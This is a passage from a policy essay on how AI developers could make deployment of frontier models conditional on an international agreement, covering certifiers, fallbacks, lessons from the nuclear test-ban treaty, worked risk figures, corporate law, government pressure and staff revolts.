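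If a developer receives no decision on deployment, it should wait. OpenAI has built a small version of this rule into its monitoring. According to Fortune (2026), its tools alert safety staff to worrying behaviour by a model and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves the alert within 30 minutes. A deployment condition could work the same way over months, with the block staying in place if the certifier missed its deadline or the board could not agree.

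Anyone can see whether a treaty has entered into force, so the certifier matters most for the fallback, where someone must judge whether the substitute safeguards are good enough. Anthropic has taken a step towards an independent judge. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its board, can now request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's history of the policy. The trust and the board must both approve a report if Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals are already creating much of the risk. But not every large advance needs the trust's approval, and the company can rewrite the policy.

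At a review, the certifier examines the state of the talks and the evidence on safety, then decides whether to keep blocking deployment or allow the fallback. If the condition instead expired on a set date, a developer that wanted to deploy would only have to wait. The fallback must be less attractive to the developer than the agreement, so that the developer has no motive to let the talks fail.

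The expected penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would gain $10 billion by deploying early and there is an 80% chance that a court would enforce the penalty. The deposit must then exceed $10 billion ÷ 0.8 = $12.5 billion. Anthropic's stock market listing raised $81 billion, so a very large developer could probably afford that. No deposit would deter a company that expected superintelligence to put it beyond the reach of courts, which is another reason for the block to apply early.

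### When a trigger becomes a veto

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows how naming too many necessary parties can keep an agreement from taking effect. It enters into force only when 44 listed states have ratified it, all of which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The list therefore covers nearly every state that might have tested a bomb. The drafters included India even though it had already announced that it would not sign.

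More than 170 states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Members may hold conferences to encourage the remaining states to ratify, but a conference cannot waive the requirement, and the treaty provides no other way to enter into force.

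Even willing parties can add up to a poor chance. If each of 44 states were 98% likely to ratify, and their decisions were independent, all of them would do so with probability

0.98⁴⁴ ≈ 41%.

With two states the figure would be 96%. A developer's trigger should therefore name only states whose absence would make the agreement useless. For AI those are probably the United States and China, which still gives each of them a veto. A rule based on shares, like the Montreal Protocol's requirement for two-thirds of consumption, would not solve this, because the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power and could meet such a rule without China.

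The test ban also shows the value of starting what can be started before a treaty enters into force. Its preparatory commission has already built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. Between 1999 and 2025 no other country openly exploded a nuclear device. Most nuclear powers had declared their own moratoriums, which achieved much of what the treaty was meant to, though a government can end a moratorium at any time. The treaty's strongest check, the right to inspect a suspicious site, will not be available until the remaining required states ratify.

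### One chance in sixteen

Suppose a developer will deploy only if four things are in place at its review date: a deal between the governments, a common standard, working inspections, and entry into force. Let each be 50% likely, and let them be independent. All the numbers in this example are invented. The chance of having all four is

0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or about 6%.

The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic, because governments that had made a deal would put more effort into the standard and the inspections. If the deal were 50% likely and each later element 80% likely once the earlier ones were in place, the chance of meeting all four requirements would be 0.5 × 0.8³ ≈ 26%. A developer that lists four reasonable requirements may still be promising, in effect, that it will most likely not deploy by that date.

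A staged plan has a substitute for each of the four elements. National laws in both countries could replace the agreement, a regulator's standard could replace the common standard, chip counts and embedded evaluators could replace full inspections, and provisional application could replace entry into force. Suppose each original element has a 50% chance of being achieved, and each substitute has a 60% chance of being available if the original fails. The chance of having either the original or its substitute is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 for each element, and 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% for all four if they are independent.

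The table compares this plan with a hard dependency and with a condition that simply lapses.

| Plan | Deploys under the full agreement | Deploys with substitutes | Deploys with neither | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard dependency | 6% | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Staged plan | 6% | 35% | 0% | 59% |
| Condition lapses at the review date | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0% |

Whether the staged plan is safer depends on what happens while the developer waits. Suppose deployment carries a 2% risk of catastrophe under the full agreement, 5% with substitutes and 20% with neither, and waiting carries a 10% risk because a less careful rival may deploy first. The total risk is then about 9.5% under the hard dependency, 7.8% under the staged plan and 18.9% if the condition lapses.

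If waiting carried only a 2% risk, the hard dependency would be safest, with a risk of 2% compared with 3% for the staged plan. The two plans are equally risky when waiting is as risky as deploying with substitutes, which is 5% here. People who trust the substitutes and fear the rivals will prefer the staged plan, while those who think nobody can yet align a superintelligence will estimate the risk of deployment at far above 5% and prefer to wait.

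The plan could also open a middle stage, such as supervised medical research at one closed site, when any three places are filled. On these figures, that is 82% likely. But some places are more important than others. A missing ratification may matter little, whereas without any working inspections the developer can't tell whether its rivals are holding back.

The same political change could also remove several substitutes at once, in which case the 41% is too high. For example, a government that rejects a treaty because it opposes regulation will probably reject a strict national law too. A good plan therefore includes at least one substitute that needs no new law, such as an evaluator to whom the company has already given access.

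### Investors and directors

ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its short delay. This is weak evidence that investors will tolerate delays, since other news may have moved the price and Amodei had also assured readers that he opposed a full stop. A condition that might keep the company's best product off the market for a decade would test investors' patience much more.

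A developer lowers its risk of being sued if it describes the condition before it sells shares, because buyers can then take it into account in the price. Existing shareholders may sue if the developer adds a strict condition later, or if it advertises one that it does not intend to keep. Waiting for agreement also costs money, because the developer must keep paying for the data centres it has leased. It can reduce the loss by using them to serve customers with older models or to do safety research.

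Directors have some freedom to accept these costs. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, its directors must consider only its mission when deciding safety and security questions. Directors of an ordinary company can also defend a delay as a sensible way to avoid disaster and lawsuits, but they have less room to put the public ahead of shareholders.

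This freedom protects directors who choose to wait but doesn't require them to. Under the statute, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue over how directors strike the balance. The next board can repeal a board policy. A condition in the company's certificate of incorporation would last longer, because changing it takes a shareholder vote. A contract with the certifier would give an outsider the right to sue.

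A court might not enforce a promise that is too rigid. In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), Delaware's supreme court refused to enforce a merger deal that left a board no way to change course when a better offer arrived. Courts are probably more likely to enforce a condition with a review date and a fallback than a promise never to deploy. Companies that write conditions about one another's conduct also need advice on competition law, since regulators may treat matching promises as an agreement to restrict supply.

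### Pressure from governments

A company's promise does not bind its government. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. An administration could use the act to demand a model that the developer had promised to hold back, although lawyers dispute whether the act could be used to force a company to train a new one. Just after OpenAI's September pause, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to the Korea Herald.

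The condition should therefore cover such an order. The developer could promise to supply only what the law required, to tell the certifier about the order if it legally could, and to keep blocking all other uses. Without this last promise, the developer could use one military contract as an excuse for a general release.

Foreign governments could also exploit the condition by refusing to sign, so the developer must be able to use the fallback without the refusing government's consent. The same applies to the US government, which could block a deal to protect companies that had made no such promise. Mowshowitz grants that an official with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it as "a point of limitless leverage", so a government certifier needs published criteria and an appeal process.

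### When staff disagree

Employees can enforce a deployment condition that courts cannot. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman's September remarks about a joint pause came after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. A developer that broke a clear promise could lose people it cannot easily replace. Anthropic already has an anonymous channel for staff to report violations of its policy, and a deployment condition could let them report directly to the certifier.

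Staff can also defeat a restraint on their company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, which it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A certifier that told a company to stop could face a similar revolt, especially if employees' shares lost value while rivals were hiring. Employees who left would take their knowledge to a developer whose plans didn't depend on an agreement.

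A company can prepare for this by explaining the condition when it recruits and letting staff keep earning their shares during a wait. It could also set aside worthwhile safety work for researchers whose projects stop. Some staff would still leave, but those who wanted to avoid the condition would have fewer places to go if several leading companies adopted it.

### Pretexts for delay and for racing

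A condition can serve people who have no interest in safety. A developer that is behind can demand ever stricter terms to delay the leader, and a government can do the same to gain time for its own companies. Criteria fixed in advance make this harder, because the certifier checks only whether the developer has met them. Any change to the criteria should apply only from the next review.

Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a developer has paused for safety or for commercial reasons. In September, while Altman was discussing a safety pause, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. Siddiqui reports both, and nothing suggests that one was a cover for the other. But a company with too few chips for its next training run could easily describe the delay as a safety measure. The company could help show whether capabilities work had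 slowed by publishing how it used its compute during the pause.

The opposite pretext is more dangerous, because the developer gives up nothing by using it. A company can say it would gladly stop if everyone else did, then use their refusal to justify going faster, and each of its rivals can do the same. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead the industry towards better practices also drives others to race towards superintelligence. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's weaker promises as an excuse to weaken their own.

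A developer can answer that suspicion by doing more than making a conditional promise. It could agree in advance to stop within 30 days if named rivals accepted the same terms, deposit the signed offer with the certifier, and admit the inspectors who would check it. Until the rivals signed, it would keep blocking the use of the most capable models for AI research, subject only to the stated fallback.
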